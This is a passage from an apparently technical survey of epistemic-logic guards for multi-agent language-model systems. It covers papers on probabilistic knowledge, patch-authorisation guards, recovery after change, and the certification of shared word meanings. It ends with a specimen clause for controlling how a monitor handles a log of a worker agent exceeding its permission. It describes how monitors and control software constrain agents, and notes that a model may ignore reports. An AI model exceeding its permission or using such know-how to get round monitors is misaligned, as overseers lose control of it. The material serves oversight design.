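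Nasiri and colleagues let agents consider some histories more likely than others. Each agent gives a positive weight to every history it cannot rule out, and it knows a statement if the statement has probability 1. Because the weights are all positive, a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is true in every one of those histories. The guard's decision therefore depends only on which histories are possible, and confidence short of certainty does not affect it.

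They also prove that an algorithm can always evaluate the guard's condition if it contains no $K$ inside another $K$, even though there are infinitely many possible sequences of calls. The theorem does not cover common knowledge, conditions such as "at least 99% likely", or $K_cK_m\neg f$, which the coordinator needs to resume the work. A third result is that if $r$ useful calls remain, the model proposes the next useful one with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at each step, and no other proposal undoes progress, then the expected number of steps is at most $r/\varepsilon$. Three agents need three calls to share all their secrets, so a model that proposes the right call a quarter of the time needs at most 12 steps on average.

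All these proofs are about calls in which both agents share everything. The architecture also allows one-way messages and announcements, but Nasiri and colleagues have not yet defined how these change what agents know. They present the memory and learning components as a design, and their experiments are still under way.

### Disagreement and change

Shan and colleagues built and tested a guard, a program that authorises a security patch only if every way of filling in the open fields leads to the same action.

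They prove that if one rule for merging the three models' answers leaves more possibilities open than another, it never authorises an action that the other would withhold. This is because an action that is right in every world of a set is also right in every world of its subsets. In the tests, letting a definite value override "unknown" led to wrong authorisations in 6 of the 12 cases where the system should have abstained. Letting the latest proposal replace the others led to between 2 and 4 wrong authorisations, depending only on the order in which the proposals arrived.

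Only one role may write to the shared record, and the software blocked all 72 attempts by other roles. This protects the record from unauthorised agents but does not ensure that its contents are true. The results are also weak evidence about real security flaws, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the same policy that the program applies.

In the examples so far, agents never lose knowledge, because secrets do not change. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) considers agents whose environment changes without warning. Each agent stores the worlds it considers possible. It deletes worlds that new evidence rules out, and if its predictions keep failing, it gathers more evidence and restores worlds it had deleted. Every agent must know the new situation within $\alpha$ steps of a change and keep knowing it for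 at least $\beta$ steps. Any failure shows up within $\alpha+\beta$ steps, so a program can check this requirement while the system runs.

In simulations, agents repeatedly chose among 16 options with uncertain rewards, which changed partway through. Ten agents that shared statistics at every step took about 600 steps to recover and sent 50,000 messages. Agents that sent a message only when they detected a change recovered in about 400 steps and sent 20 messages. But with 300 agents in a ring, news of the change spread slowly and recovery took 950 steps.

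The simulations involved no language models, whose predictions would be harder to compare with observations. The agents sometimes raised false alarms, so what Alshammari and Bennis call knowledge is belief in the sense of epistemic logic. A guard that relied on these stored worlds could permit an action when its condition was actually false.

### Certifying shared meanings

Even an accurate record does not help if two agents use its words differently. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, test this directly. Two agents judge whether a word applies to each of a sample of events, and may also answer "neutral". Let $k$ be the number of events on which both give a definite answer, and $c$ the number of these on which they contradict each other. The method calculates an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction,

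$$u = \frac{2c + z^2 + z\sqrt{z^2 + 4c(1 - c/k)}}{2(k + z^2)},$$

where $z$ is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. It certifies the word if $u$ is below a chosen limit and the agents gave definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents then use only certified words.

If the agents never contradict each other, $u$ simplifies to $z^2/(k+z^2)$, so certifying a word at a limit of 5% takes at least 52 events. The formula is an approximation, although Schoenegger and colleagues treat its 95% confidence as guaranteed. If the true rate is just over 5%, the chance of seeing no contradiction in 52 events is about 7%. An exact calculation would require 59 events.

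In one experiment, two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, were trained on different examples of content moderation that used a vocabulary of six words. The method certified only "benign" and "sensitive". Restricting the models to these two words reduced disagreement on 50 new events from 5.3% to 2.6%, but it also removed "harmful" and "escalate", which moderators could hardly do without. In simulations with agents that used words at random, the method certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs, which is the right outcome but leaves the agents with no certified words for important decisions.

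Certification covers single words, so two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly and keep using words the same way afterwards. In a simulation, changing one agent's use of a word raised disagreement from 2.2 to 4.6% until a new round of tests removed the word. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two agents can misread the same log entry in the same way.

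### Delivered but perhaps not understood

If a guard's record shows that the monitor's report is in the coordinator's context, and only genuine reports can enter that context, then $K_cf$ is true. But the coordinator may have overlooked or misunderstood the report, and so may not explicitly know $f$. No record of messages can show whether it does, since even a model that acknowledges a report may then ignore it.

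Guards are also better at preventing actions than at causing them. A guard can enforce "start a replacement *only if* there was a violation" by refusing every other attempt to start one, but it cannot enforce "start a replacement *whenever* there was a violation", because the model may never output that action. To enforce the second kind of rule, the designer needs a program that acts by itself or calls a person after a deadline.

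### A specimen clause

The following clause applies to a monitor that is about to delete its copy of a log entry. The controller is again the ordinary software around the language models.

The monitor may delete its copy of entry *n* only if it knows that the coordinator knows that the worker exceeded its permission ($K_mK_cf$). The controller reads entry *n* directly from the log and attaches it to the monitor's report. It delivers no report without an entry, and it marks reports in a way that no other text can imitate. It keeps the report in the coordinator's context until the case closes. The coordinator acknowledges the report by its entry number, and the controller accepts the acknowledgement only if that report is in the coordinator's context. The controller then marks the acknowledgement in the same way and puts it into the monitor's context. It deletes the copy only if the case is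 open and its record contains the entry, the delivered report and the delivered acknowledgement, all with number *n*. Otherwise it refuses and names the missing item. If the acknowledgement is missing after ten minutes, the controller keeps the copy and notifies a person. Any change to a model, a prompt or the log format suspends the permission to delete until both agents have passed their tests again.

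If every entry is genuine, items 2 to 5 guarantee the condition in item 1. The entry in the coordinator's context proves $f$, so $K_cf$ is true. The monitor has an acknowledgement that it could have received only if the report was in the coordinator's context. The report stays there while the case is open, so $K_mK_cf$ is also true.

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The log contained entry *n* | The record |
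| The report is in the coordinator's context | The record |
| The acknowledgement is in the monitor's context | The record |
| An entry appears only after a violation | Protection of the log, and tests in which someone tries to forge entries |
| The monitor cannot delete the copy in any other way | A review of its access rights |
| The coordinator understands that the entry means a violation | Tests on a sample of entries, including harmless ones |
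| The coordinator acts on the report without a reminder | Test runs that differ only in whether the report is there |

A 99% rule for the last row needs the same support as the one for forged log entries: 299 independent test runs without a failure. It again assumes that the agent behaves in use as it does in tests. If the coordinator fails too often, the designer can instead have the controller start the replacement worker as soon as it reads the entry.
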